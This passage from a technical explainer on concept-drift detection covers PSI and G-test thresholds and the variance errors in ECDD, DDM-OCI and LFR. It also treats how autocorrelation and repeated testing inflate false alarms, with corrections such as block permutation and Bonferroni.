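where the sum covers every category in both the reference and the test window. O is the observed count, and E is the count to expect if both windows have the same distribution. To find E, the test pools the two windows, works out each category's share of the total, and multiplies it by the size of each window.

Without drift, G has approximately a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where r is the number of categories. One degree of freedom is lost because the shares must add up to 1. At a significance level of 5%, the threshold is 3.84 for two categories, 9.49 for five and 16.92 for ten. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the windows or on how common each category is, so all features with the same number of categories can use the same one.

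Ba gives the example of a bank's chatbot that sorts 5,000 customer requests a week into five categories. Questions about balances rise from 1,250 one week to 1,650 the next, and three of the other categories shrink. Pooling the two weeks gives an expected 1,450 balance questions in each. Over all five categories, G is roughly 90, far above the threshold of 9.49.

The approximation needs enough data in every category, and the usual rule is an expected count of at least 5 in each. Ba simulated 10,000 pairs of drift-free samples with five categories and tested them at a 5% significance level. The actual false-alarm rate was 5.8% with 100 records in each sample and 5.1% with 500.

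Many companies instead use the Population Stability Index (PSI). If pⱼ and qⱼ are the shares of category j in the two samples, PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ/qⱼ). Banks use it to check whether current customers still resemble those in the data behind a credit model. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a significant change that requires action. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, object that people use these cut-offs without reference to error rates. They show that, without drift, PSI/(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sample sizes, has approximately the same chi-square distribution as G. The table applies this result to ten bins.

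| Records in each sample | PSI threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate with cut-off 0.10 | False-alarm rate with cut-off 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.338 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.169 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 0.085 | 1.8% | under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A fixed cut-off therefore raises constant false alarms on small samples and misses real changes in large ones. The chatbot's PSI of 0.036 counts as "little change", but the 5% threshold for samples of that size is only 0.0038. Ba calls the fixed cut-offs misleading for this reason and would keep them only as labels.

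That criticism is right about false alarms, but a fixed cut-off also reflects someone's judgment about how large a change has to be to matter. The G-test includes no such judgment, so with enough data it will signal changes too small to affect any decision. A team still has to check the size of the change after an alarm.

The chi-square formula can be badly wrong when some bins contain few observations. Singh monitored 14 features of census data with a PSI cut-off of 0.2, drawing every daily batch from the reference data so that there was no drift. With batches of 100, PSI raised an alarm on 29 days out of 30. The formula predicts about 7 days, assuming ten bins per feature, independent features and an alarm whenever any feature passes the cut-off. With batches of 200, it predicts almost no alarms, but there were 1.6 on average. Sparse bins are the likely cause, because some census features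 have many rare values. An empty bin makes the logarithm in PSI undefined, so software has to substitute a small number, which can sharply increase PSI.

### Limits found by simulation

When no formula gives the threshold, a designer can still assume a family of distributions and find the threshold by simulation. The computer generates many drift-free streams from the family and adjusts the threshold until false alarms are as rare as intended. Ross and colleagues did this for their detector, ECDD (EWMA for Concept Drift Detection). It monitors an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, of the classifier's errors:

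Zₜ = (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λXₜ.

Here Xₜ is 1 if prediction t is wrong and 0 if it is right. With λ = 0.2, the value Ross and colleagues chose, the newest prediction has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. ECDD compares Zₜ with p̂, the plain average of all the errors so far, which reacts much more slowly. It signals drift when Zₜ > p̂ + Lσ, where L is the control limit and σ is the standard deviation of Zₜ. If errors are independent and have a constant probability p, then

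σ² = p(1 − p) × λ/(2 − λ) × (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ).

The last factor is close to 1 after ten predictions, and λ/(2 − λ) is 1/9. At an error rate of 10%, σ is therefore √0.09/3 = 0.1.

A weighted average with λ = 0.2 varies about as much as a plain average of nine predictions, which is too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. Its distribution is also more skewed when errors are rare, so the same L gives a different ARL0 at different error rates. Ross and colleagues used simulations to find the L that gives a chosen ARL0 at each of many error rates, then fitted a polynomial in p to the results. After every prediction, ECDD puts its current estimate p̂ into the polynomial to get a new limit. The simulations are slow, but the designer runs them only once, before monitoring starts.

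The aim is to give a detector the same ARL0 on any data. Ross and colleagues compared their detector with others, including the Paired Classifier method, which has a window size and a threshold but no way to adjust them to the stream. They tuned this method to an ARL0 of 600 on one artificial dataset. With the same settings and type of classifier, its ARL0 on a second dataset was 285, so false alarms came more than twice as often.

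Anyone who wants to use ECDD should recompute the limits, because the printed polynomials contain serious errors. They give these values of L:

| Intended ARL0 | L at a 10% error rate | L at a 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | −0.13 |
| 400 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| 1,000 | 1.91 | 2.37 |

A longer run length needs a higher limit, so the limit for 1,000 can't be lower than the one for 400. At an error rate of 10%, a limit of 1.91 puts the alarm level at 0.1 + 1.91 × 0.1 = 0.291. Any two errors within four consecutive predictions raise Zₜ to at least 0.302, and such a pair turns up within 47 predictions on average, so the true ARL0 is at most 47. The negative limit in the first row is even worse because it puts the alarm level below the average error rate.

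The printed pseudo-code also uses p(1 − p) where the main text correctly uses its square root. At a 10% error rate, this shrinks σ from 0.1 to 0.03, so with the limit for an ARL0 of 400, almost every error would raise an alarm. Ross and colleagues ran most of their experiments with ARL0s of 100 and 600, and the table has no row for 600, so the mistakes may affect only the printed version. But software that copies the table also copies its mistakes. In the 2023 comparison of nine detectors, ECDD averaged 905 false alarms per drift-free stream, and faulty limits could be one reason.

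### The assumptions inside one threshold

A single threshold combines several assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Assumption | DDM | G-test | ECDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the null distribution | Normal | Chi-square | Simulated from independent errors with a constant rate |
| Variance | p(1 − p)/i | Implied by the counts | p(1 − p) × λ/(2 − λ), once the stream is under way |
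| Baseline | Lowest point so far, treated as exact | Reference window, with its sampling error included | Average so far, treated as exact |
| Independence | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Number of looks | One | One | Many, through ARL0 |

A threshold set from a distribution with the right shape but the wrong variance will still be wrong. DDM-OCI, a version of DDM for data with one rare class, assumes that its statistic is normally distributed, with a variance taken from the binomial formula. Yu and colleagues attribute the method's many false alarms to the statistic not following this distribution.

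The Page–Hinkley test, another popular drift detector, is often used without accounting for variance. It is a form of CUSUM in which each observation adds its excess over a baseline μ₀, minus an allowance K, to a running sum, with an alarm threshold H. In industrial quality control, engineers choose H to give a particular ARL0 and, for normal data, express K and H as multiples of the standard deviation. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) find little or no discussion of variance in the drift-detection literature. Yet ARL0 depends strongly on the variance. With K = 0.05 and H = 5, a standard approximation for normal data gives an ARL0 of about 6,700 if the standard deviation is 0.3, and about 830 if it is 0.4.

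The baseline μ₀ is usually an estimate too. In quality control, it is a target or comes from separate, earlier data. Franck and colleagues note that drift detectors most often use the average of all observations so far, including the current one, so observations made after a drift gradually shift the baseline they are compared against.

Sampling error in the baseline also raises the false-alarm rate. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% makes three errors or fewer in its first 50 predictions in a quarter of streams, so ECDD estimates a rate of 6% or less. With an estimate of 6% and the printed limit for an ARL0 of 400, any two consecutive errors raise an alarm. At the true error rate, that happens about once in 110 predictions. For PSI with five categories, Ba calculates that the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 31.5% if a team treats a reference sample as exact when it is no larger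 than the new one.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend in a data stream. Just before introducing DDM, Gama and colleagues say that it is hard to assume examples are independent and identically distributed over long periods. Suppose, for example, that every record enters the stream twice. The classifier then gets both copies right or both wrong, so 400 predictions carry as much information as 200, and the true standard deviation is 41% larger than the formula gives. A threshold set at three assumed standard deviations is then at 2.1 true standard deviations, which raises the false-alarm rate of a single test from 0.13% to 1.7%.

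The last assumption is that the test is run only once. The G-test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison of two windows, and Ba notes that a team running the test every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, even if all the other assumptions hold. ECDD avoids this problem because its simulations cover the whole run up to the first false alarm.

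## What a wrong distribution does to false alarms and missed drifts

If a designer underestimates how much a test statistic varies, the threshold ends up too close to the statistic's ordinary values, and false alarms become more common. Overestimating the variation puts the threshold too far away, so the detector misses drifts or finds them late.

For a normally distributed statistic, one formula covers both errors. Suppose the threshold is z assumed standard deviations above the mean, and the true standard deviation is c times the assumed one. The threshold is then only z/c true standard deviations above the mean, so the true false-alarm rate is

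1 − Φ(z/c),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If a drift raises the mean by d true standard deviations, the power is 1 − Φ(z/c − d). The table applies both formulas to a threshold of three assumed standard deviations and a drift of four true ones.

| True spread ÷ assumed spread (c) | Real distance of the threshold | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
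| 0.5 | 6.0 | one in a billion | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | 0.009% | 60% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.13% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 98% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 99% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 16% | over 99% |

A wrong spread changes the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is strict. With c = 1.5, an intended rate of 5% becomes 14%, which is less than three times as high, while an intended rate of 0.13% becomes 17 times as high. Detectors that run a test after every observation need strict thresholds, so they are especially sensitive to a wrong spread.

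An assumed spread that is too large is harder to notice, because a detector that never raises an alarm looks the same as a good detector on a stable stream. This error can happen when the designer estimates the spread from a reference window that already contains a drift. If the mean moved by two standard deviations halfway through that window, the estimate is 41% too high. A threshold of three assumed standard deviations is then 4.2 true standard deviations, and the power in the table's example falls from 84% to 40%.

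Raising the threshold until the false alarms stop can also eliminate a test's power to detect drift. In Oda's experiments, the Page–Hinkley test at its default settings had a false-alarm figure of 13% and missed 5% of drifts. With a threshold high enough to remove every false alarm on drift-free streams, it missed all the drifts in SEA, a standard artificial stream in which the labelling rule changes.

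### Treating a weighted average as a plain one

DDM-OCI, the version of DDM for data with one rare class, shows how large the error in the spread can get. It monitors recall, the share of rare-class cases that the classifier recognises, because the overall error rate can hide a failure on the rare class. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (Wang and Abraham, 2015) gives an example with 20 rare cases, such as defective products, in every 100. The classifier at first recognises 15 of them and makes 20 errors overall. After a drift it recognises only 5, but it also flags fewer good products as defective, so it still makes 20 errors and DDM cannot detect the drift from the overall error rate.

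DDM-OCI tracks recall with an exponentially weighted average, as ECDD does for errors. After each rare-class case, it updates

R ← ηR + (1 − η)I,

where I is 1 if the classifier recognised the case and 0 if it didn't. With η = 0.9, the newest case has a weight of 10%. But DDM-OCI takes its limits from DDM, with a variance of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true recall and N is the number of rare-class cases so far. That is the variance of a plain average, in which all N cases count equally. Wang and Abraham identify this mismatch as the reason for DDM-OCI's frequent false alarms.

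To find the true variance, write R as a sum over past cases, newest first:

R = (1 − η)(I_N + ηI_{N−1} + η²I_{N−2} + …).

If the cases are independent, each I has variance p(1 − p), and the variances add up with squared weights:

Var(R) = p(1 − p)(1 − η)²(1 + η² + η⁴ + …) = p(1 − p)(1 − η)/(1 + η).

ECDD uses this variance, with λ = 1 − η. For η = 0.9, it equals p(1 − p)/19, so R is as precise as a plain average of 19 cases, however long the stream has run. The assumed variance, however, keeps shrinking as N grows.

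| Rare-class cases so far | True spread ÷ assumed spread | Three assumed standard deviations are really | Share of the time R is beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.31 | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 0.41 | about 34% |
| 10,000 | 22.9 | 0.13 | about 45% |

Suppose the true recall is 80% and the classifier has seen 1,000 rare cases. The assumed standard deviation is 0.013, which puts the limit at 0.76. If R is at its average of 0.80 and the classifier misses the next case, R drops to 0.72, so one ordinary mistake is enough to trigger an alarm.

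### Linear Four Rates

Wang and Abraham's own detector, Linear Four Rates (LFR), keeps the weighted average but works out its distribution by simulation. (It is also the first stage of HLFR.) It tracks four rates:

- the share of positive cases that the classifier calls positive, which is recall
- the share of negative cases that it calls negative
- the share of its positive predictions that are correct
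- the share of its negative predictions that are correct.

Each new case updates two of the four, one according to its true label and one according to the prediction.

For each rate, LFR needs the distribution of R when nothing has changed, which has no convenient formula except when p = 0.5. The designer therefore simulates it by drawing N independent results, each correct with probability p, combining them with the weights above, and repeating this many times. The outer quantiles of the simulated values become the warning and detection limits. Very strict limits need a lot of simulation, since it takes about a million simulated values to get ten beyond a limit of 1 in 100,000. But, as with ECDD, the simulation runs before monitoring starts, and the limits go into a table indexed by p, η, N and the significance level. During monitoring, LFR estimates p with the plain average so far and looks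 up the nearest entry, so the work per observation is constant, or O(1).

The published pseudo-code for LFR starts R at 0.5 but leaves this starting value out of the simulation. After the first prediction, R is 0.45 or 0.55 for the rates just updated, while the matching simulated values can't exceed 0.27, so R is already above its upper limit. An implementation should either add the starting value to the simulation or delay testing until its influence fades, after about 40 updates.

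Wang and Abraham compared their method, LFR, with DDM, DDM-OCI and a simpler version of LFR called Naïve Four Rates (NFR). NFR uses plain averages of the same four rates, with limits based on a normal distribution, and compares each rate with the running average of its own earlier values. The variance it assumes, p(1 − p)/N, is about right for that comparison when errors are independent, so NFR doesn't share DDM-OCI's fault. But NFR reacts slowly. After 1,000 cases, a plain average needs another 9,000 to move 90% of the way to a new rate, while LFR's weighted average needs 22. In their simulations, LFR had more power soon after a drift, and NFR caught up later and did better on small changes.

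The experiment used six artificial settings with 100 streams each, and 100 reshuffled versions of each of four public datasets. An alarm counted as correct if it came soon after a drift (within 200 predictions in the artificial streams). In Balance1, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while recall stays the same. In Imbalance1, the positive class shrinks from half the cases to a tenth, but recall and precision (the third of LFR's rates) don't change. Hyperplane is the stream with a moving class boundary on which HLFR lost some true drifts.

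| Data (drifts in all 100 streams) | Detections | LFR | NFR | DDM | DDM-OCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance1 (100) | Correct | 38 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| | False | 6 | 77 | 36 | 304 |
| Imbalance1 (100) | Correct | 95 | 59 | 0 | 4 |
| | False | 18 | 81 | 16 | 259 |
| SEA (300) | Correct | 142 | 29 | 17 | 26 |
| | False | 72 | 32 | 54 | 658 |
| Hyperplane (800) | Correct | 671 | 598 | 345 | 149 |
| | False | 84 | 56 | 73 | 826 |

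DDM-OCI had the most false detections on all ten datasets, even though Wang and Abraham had widened its limit from 3 assumed standard deviations to 20 in the artificial settings. Under the variance formula, 20 assumed standard deviations are only 1.7 true ones after 2,500 positive cases, so R still falls beyond the wider limit about 4% of the time.

The comparison between LFR and the other detectors is weaker evidence. Wang and Abraham say they chose the settings "to show the dominating performance of LFR". In the artificial settings, LFR's significance level was 1 in 100,000 and NFR's was 1 in 1,000, so NFR would have raised more false alarms even if both sets of limits had been exact. On the public datasets, LFR's level was 1 in 10,000. On two of them, SEA and Hyperplane, LFR found more of the drifts than NFR or DDM but also had more false detections. On USENET2, a small stream of news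 messages, LFR made 3 correct detections, while NFR made 17 and DDM-OCI made 21.

### When errors come in runs

LFR's simulated limits still assume that errors are independent. This experiment couldn't test that assumption because Wang and Abraham generated the artificial results independently and shuffled the public datasets within each concept, which removes any dependence over time. Many other experiments can't test it either. *CaDrift* (2026) applied the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether a series is correlated with its own past, to three popular generators of artificial streams (SEA, Sine and RandomRBF) and found no such correlation.

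In real streams, observations often depend on earlier ones. A storm, for instance, delays many flights in a row. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) points out that such dependence can occur even when the concept stays fixed, so it isn't itself a sign of drift.

The simplest model of dependence is first-order autocorrelation. Neighbouring observations have correlation ρ, those two steps apart have ρ², and those k steps apart have ρᵏ. The variance of an average of n observations includes the covariance of every pair. For large n, this multiplies the usual σ²/n by

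1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = 1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so 300 observations carry as much information about the mean as 100 independent ones. The true standard deviation is √3 (about 1.73) times the assumed one. For other patterns of dependence, the factor is 1 plus twice the sum of the autocorrelations at all positive lags.

In *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) measured how often labels repeat in real datasets. In Electricity, the New South Wales price data on which Gama and colleagues tested DDM, a "down" follows a "down" 87% of the time and an "up" follows an "up" 83% of the time. For a series with two values, ρ is the sum of these probabilities minus 1, which gives 0.70 for Electricity. In a dataset of flight delays, ρ is 0.15. The table shows what happens, for a long-window average,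 to a threshold set at three times the assumed standard deviation.

| ρ | Variance multiplied by | Real distance of the threshold | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 5.2 | 0.00001% |
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| 0.15 (flight delays) | 1.35 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 4.2% |
| 0.70 (electricity prices) | 5.7 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.7 | 25% |

The first row shows the opposite error. If high and low values tend to alternate, averages vary less than the designer assumes, and the detector misses drifts it could have found.

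The correlations for the two real datasets were computed from the labels, not from a classifier's errors. A classifier that always predicted "down" would make errors with exactly the same correlation as the labels, but a good classifier's errors might be much less clustered. An engineer who monitors errors should therefore measure the autocorrelation of those errors.

Autocorrelation also inflates the variance of weighted averages. For R, the factor is (1 + ηρ)/(1 − ηρ), which is 2.6 when η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. By the normal approximation, an LFR limit meant for 1 false alarm in 100,000 tests then gives about 1 in 230. ECDD's simulated limits also assume independence, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the model they ran on the Electricity dataset ignores possible autocorrelation and seasonal trends.

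Dependence between observations reduces the information they carry, and setting the limits correctly doesn't restore it. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) studied a quality-control chart for the ratio of two measurements, with limits adjusted to keep the ARL0 at 200. In one setting, detecting a 1% change took an average of 1.5 samples when the autocorrelation was 0.1 and 4.6 samples when it was 0.7.

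### Why distribution-free tests fail too

A permutation test, such as the one in HLFR, compares the real order of the data with shuffled orders, so it needs no formula for the null distribution. It works for data with any distribution, but only if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely when there is no drift. Dependent observations usually aren't exchangeable. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) explains that shuffling destroys the local structure of the series. Shuffling breaks up runs of high or low values, so window averages vary less in the shuffled series than in the real one, and an ordinary run in the real data looks like drift.

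*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) measured the effect on drift-free series of 120 observations with ρ = 0.5. A permutation test for a change in the mean at any of many possible dates, run at the 5% significance level, raised a false alarm in 488 of 1,000 series. At a single fixed date, the variance factor of 3 would produce false alarms in about 26% of series. The search over dates accounts for the rest, because a run of high values is more likely to look like a change when the test checks many dates.

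More data won't necessarily help. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) warns that the error rate of a permutation test for zero autocorrelation can be "shockingly different" from the intended level however long the series gets. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is distribution-free for independent data, but *FLAME* (2024) reports that KSWIN, a drift detector based on that test, raises many false alarms on strongly periodic data when its window is large.

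Values can also be dependent without being correlated. In series generated by a GARCH model, which imitates financial returns, calm and turbulent periods alternate, but a high value doesn't raise the expected next value. *DOMIC* (2026), which tests for changes in the relationship between variables, found that ordinary permutation raised false alarms in 8.5% of drift-free GARCH series and 24.5% of series with first-order autocorrelation. Its check for dependence therefore also includes the autocorrelation of the squared values.

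### Shuffling blocks instead of observations

One remedy is to cut the series into blocks and shuffle the blocks, which leaves the order within each block intact. The circular version first joins the end of the series to its beginning, so blocks can start anywhere. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* tried several block lengths on the same kind of series and measured the power to detect a rise of 0.85 standard deviations halfway through.

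| What the test shuffles | False-alarm rate (intended: 5%) | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Single observations | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10.4% | 70.4% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7.3% | 56.2% |
| Blocks of 15 | 5.5% | 40.6% |
| Blocks of 20 | 4.5% | 22.0% |

Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but leave fewer pieces to rearrange. With blocks of 20, there are only six. Much of the power is therefore lost because the series is short, and a reference period of several thousand observations would allow many long blocks.

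In *DOMIC*, shuffling blocks lowered the false-alarm rate to between 3.5% and 5.0%. But in another experiment, the test raised an alarm in 7.0% of series with the weaker of two changes, no more often than in series with no change.

*ARC* (2026) found a similar trade-off in estimating when a change happened. It builds confidence sets that should contain the true date 90% of the time. With ρ = 0.5 and ordinary permutation, its five sharpest methods produced sets that averaged two or three observations and contained the true date only 24% to 30% of the time. Permuting blocks of 10 observations instead raised this to 84% to 86%, but the sets grew to between 14 and 17 observations.

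The wild bootstrap leaves the series intact and multiplies the terms of the test statistic by random weights that are correlated over time. *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions with Random Processes* (2016) tested for relationships between series rather than for drift. There, the wild bootstrap kept the false positive rate within the intended 5%, whereas with ordinary permutation the rate rose far above 5% as dependence over time grew stronger.

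### Monitoring what a model can't predict

Another remedy is to predict each observation from earlier ones and monitor the prediction errors, or residuals, as Alippi and colleagues suggest for HCDT. With first-order autocorrelation and a mean of zero, the residual is xₜ − ρxₜ₋₁, and successive residuals are uncorrelated. The usual limits then apply, with the residuals' own standard deviation.

A lasting shift shows up most strongly at the start of a residual chart. If the mean rises by Δ, the first residual rises by Δ. Later residuals rise by only (1 − ρ)Δ, or half the shift when ρ = 0.5, because each prediction is based on an observation that has already shifted. In the long run, residuals have about the same power as an average of the raw data with a corrected threshold, because dependence reduces the information in both equally.

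Even a rough model reduces false alarms. If the true ρ is 0.5 and the engineer uses 0.4, a threshold intended for a false-alarm rate of 0.13% gives about 0.6%, compared with 4.2% for an uncorrected average. The engineer must also choose a test, and according to studies reviewed in *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019), the best control chart depends on the kind of autocorrelation. CUSUM did best on first-order autoregressive data, both raw and with a neural network's one-step predictions, but other charts did better on other processes.

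Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, argue that dependent data need a different definition of drift. The usual definition compares distributions at different times, but a single stream has only one value at each time. Their example is a process that starts at −1 or 1 with equal probability and switches to the other value once, at a random moment. Across many copies, the distribution is the same at every time, so there is no drift by the usual definition, although every copy changes abruptly. They propose to count a change as drift only if it is unexpected, meaning that the current model would have to be retrained to handle it, so a daily cycle that the model already predicts would not count.

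To apply this idea, they fit a model of the expected pattern, such as a trend or a cycle, and check whether a local average of the residuals still shows structure. Their method assumes that the remaining noise is independent, so any ordinary persistence left in the residuals may also look like drift.

Correcting for dependence can also remove the evidence of drift. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) points out that a sudden drift can itself produce dependence in the errors over many observations. Suppose the observations are independent but their mean rises by one standard deviation halfway through the reference data. The estimated autocorrelation is then about 0.2 at every short lag, and summing 20 lags gives a variance factor of about 9 when the true factor is 1. The resulting threshold is at least three times as far away as it should be. It is therefore safer to estimate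 the dependence from a period without known changes and keep the estimate fixed during monitoring.

Thinning, or keeping only every m-th observation, is simpler. When ρ = 0.5, keeping every fifth observation reduces the correlation between neighbors to 0.03, and a threshold intended for a false-alarm rate of 0.13% gives 0.18%. But the thinned series carries only about 56% of the information in the full one. Thinning can also fail completely if the data have a cycle. In Electricity, the autocorrelation of the labels peaks every 48 records, or once a day, so keeping one record a day would select strongly correlated records. Blocks for these data should cover at least a day, and a residual model should include the time of day.

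### Why accuracy on Electricity hides the problem

Researchers often judge a detector by the accuracy of the classifier it retrains, but on the Electricity dataset false alarms can raise that accuracy. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a predictor that ignores the inputs and raises alarms at random. After each alarm, it forgets the past and starts again from the most recent label. Its accuracy rises with the number of alarms, from 58% with none, when it always predicts "down", to 85% with an alarm after every record, when it repeats the last label. If the labels were independent, repeating the last one would be right only 51% of the time.

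Only 6 of the 16 published methods that Bifet and colleagues surveyed beat repeating the last label on the Electricity dataset. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) compared drift detectors with simple schedules on the same data, using a naive Bayes classifier. The second column comes from a stream of insect recordings with abrupt changes. ADWIN is a popular detector that adjusts its own window length.

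| Method | Accuracy on Electricity | Accuracy on insect recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Never reset the classifier | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| Reset when DDM raises an alarm | 82.4% | 61.2% |
| Reset when ADWIN raises an alarm | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| Reset every 60 records | 86.3% | 54.2% |
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 25.0% |

On Electricity, resetting the classifier on a fixed schedule beat both detectors. A detector whose limits are too tight could therefore score better than one with correct limits, because its false alarms keep the classifier close to the latest labels. So the gain Gama and colleagues reported for DDM on the electricity data is not evidence that its threshold was right. On the insect recordings, where repeating the last label is useless, the detectors did much better than scheduled resets.

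Researchers also cannot easily check the alarms, because the dates of most drifts in this market are unknown. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) describes one exception, when wholesale sales between regions began and three previously constant inputs started to fluctuate. *AIBL* (2026) still uses the data but does not measure recovery times because it has no drift markers.

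### Fitting a density of the wrong shape

Some detectors for data with many features fit a probability density to the training data, then monitor how likely new observations are under that density. A fall in likelihood suggests drift. Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams Controlling False Alarms*, name the Gaussian (normal) density and mixtures of several Gaussians as the most common choices. They object that real data may not be close to either family.

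A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance can still give the wrong threshold. For a single feature x, measured in standard deviations from its mean, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is x²/2 plus a constant, so the detector is effectively averaging x² over a window. If the data really are Gaussian, x² has a variance of 2. If they follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a similar bell shape but more extreme values, x² has a variance of 8 even after the data are rescaled to the same variance as the Gaussian. The true standard deviation of the average is then twice the assumed one, and a threshold set three assumed standard deviations above the mean has a false-alarm rate of about 6.7% in long windows. A longer window doesn't help, because the true and assumed standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

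Data with fewer extreme values have the opposite effect. If the feature is uniformly distributed, x² has a variance of only 0.8, so the same threshold is at 4.7 standard deviations. False alarms happen about once in a million tests, but the detector misses many moderate drifts.

A misfitted density can also cause a detector to miss a drift entirely. Suppose the training data form two tight clusters, one on each side of zero. A single Gaussian fitted to both is highest at zero, where there are no data. If a drift moves every observation into that gap, the likelihood goes up, and a detector that flags unlikely observations raises no alarm. A detector based on a mixture of two Gaussians would catch this drift, but only if the designer knows to allow for a second cluster.

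Resampling can correct a detector's threshold, but it leaves the assumed density unchanged. Frittoli and colleagues use the bootstrap to set the threshold for SPLL, a detector based on a Gaussian mixture, because the null distribution of its statistic depends on the distribution of the data. They draw repeated samples from the training data and record how the statistic varies. This brings the false-alarm rate close to the intended one if the training data are independent and plentiful. Resampling doesn't help detect a drift into the gap between two clusters, because the statistic still moves in the wrong direction.

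A detector that assumes no density for the data can still have incorrect thresholds. Scan-B compares recent data with a training set without assuming a distribution family, but its thresholds come from an approximation that is exact only as the threshold goes to infinity. In Frittoli and colleagues' experiments, those thresholds did not control the ARL0 accurately.

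## Allowing for repeated tests over time and across features

A detector can raise far too many false alarms even when its null distribution is exactly right, because a significance level applies to one test and most monitors run many. Suppose a monitor tests 14 independent features every day at the 5% level. On a day without drift, all 14 statistics stay below their thresholds with probability 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, so the monitor has a 51% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

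### Tests that share data

That calculation assumes independent tests, but a detector that runs a new test after every observation reuses most of its data. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, measured the effect by simulation. They drew 100 independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, after the 20th value and every later one, tested whether the average so far differed from 0. Every rejection in these 81 tests is a false alarm because the mean never changes. They repeated this 10,000 times. The last column of the table gives the corresponding probability for 81 independent tests.

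| Level of each test | Sequences with a false alarm | Average false alarms per sequence | If the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.0% | 4.08 | 98.4% |
| 1% | 6.8% | 0.77 | 55.7% |
| 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.36 | 33.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.05 | 7.8% |

Overlap hardly affects the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster. At the 5% level, that number should be 81 × 0.05 = 4.05 with or without overlap, because expected counts add up even when the tests depend on each other. The means of the first s and first t observations have a correlation of √(s/t), which is 0.98 for 20 and 21 observations and still 0.45 for 20 and 100. If the mean is unusually high after 40 observations, it will probably still be high after 41. The false alarms therefore come in long runs, with about 18 in each affected sequence and none in most sequences, whereas with independent tests almost every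 sequence would have a few.

The 81 overlapping tests still make a false alarm more likely than intended, by a factor of 4.6 at the 5% level and 7.4 at the 0.1% level. At the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is 23%, about the same as for five independent tests on separate windows of 20 values (1 − 0.95⁵). This chance grows with the length of the stream. If the threshold stays at a fixed number of standard errors, a detector like this is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

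### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction sets the level of each of m tests to α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most α, no matter how the tests depend on each other. With 14 features and an intended rate of 5%, the level of each test is 0.05/14, or 0.36%. If the features are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a drift-free day falls from 51% to 4.9%.

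This correction covers only one day, and over 30 drift-free days the chance of at least one false alarm is still 78%. To keep it below 5% for the whole month, the designer has to divide the 5% by all 420 tests, which gives a level of 0.012%. The stricter level reduces the test's power. If the statistic is normally distributed and a drift raises its mean by three standard deviations, a one-sided test detects the drift with probability 91% at a level of 5%, 62% at 0.36% and only 25% at 0.012%.

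Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when tests share data. For the 81 overlapping tests in the simulation, it would set a level of 0.06% per test. According to the table, fewer than 0.74% of sequences would then have a false alarm, although the designer was willing to accept 5%. A level of about 0.7% per test would have been strict enough to meet that 5% limit.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

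A monitor with many features can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged features that haven't really drifted. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for this. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/K,

and flags the k features with the smallest p-values. For 14 features and α = 5%, the first four limits are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.1. The procedure flags three features, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

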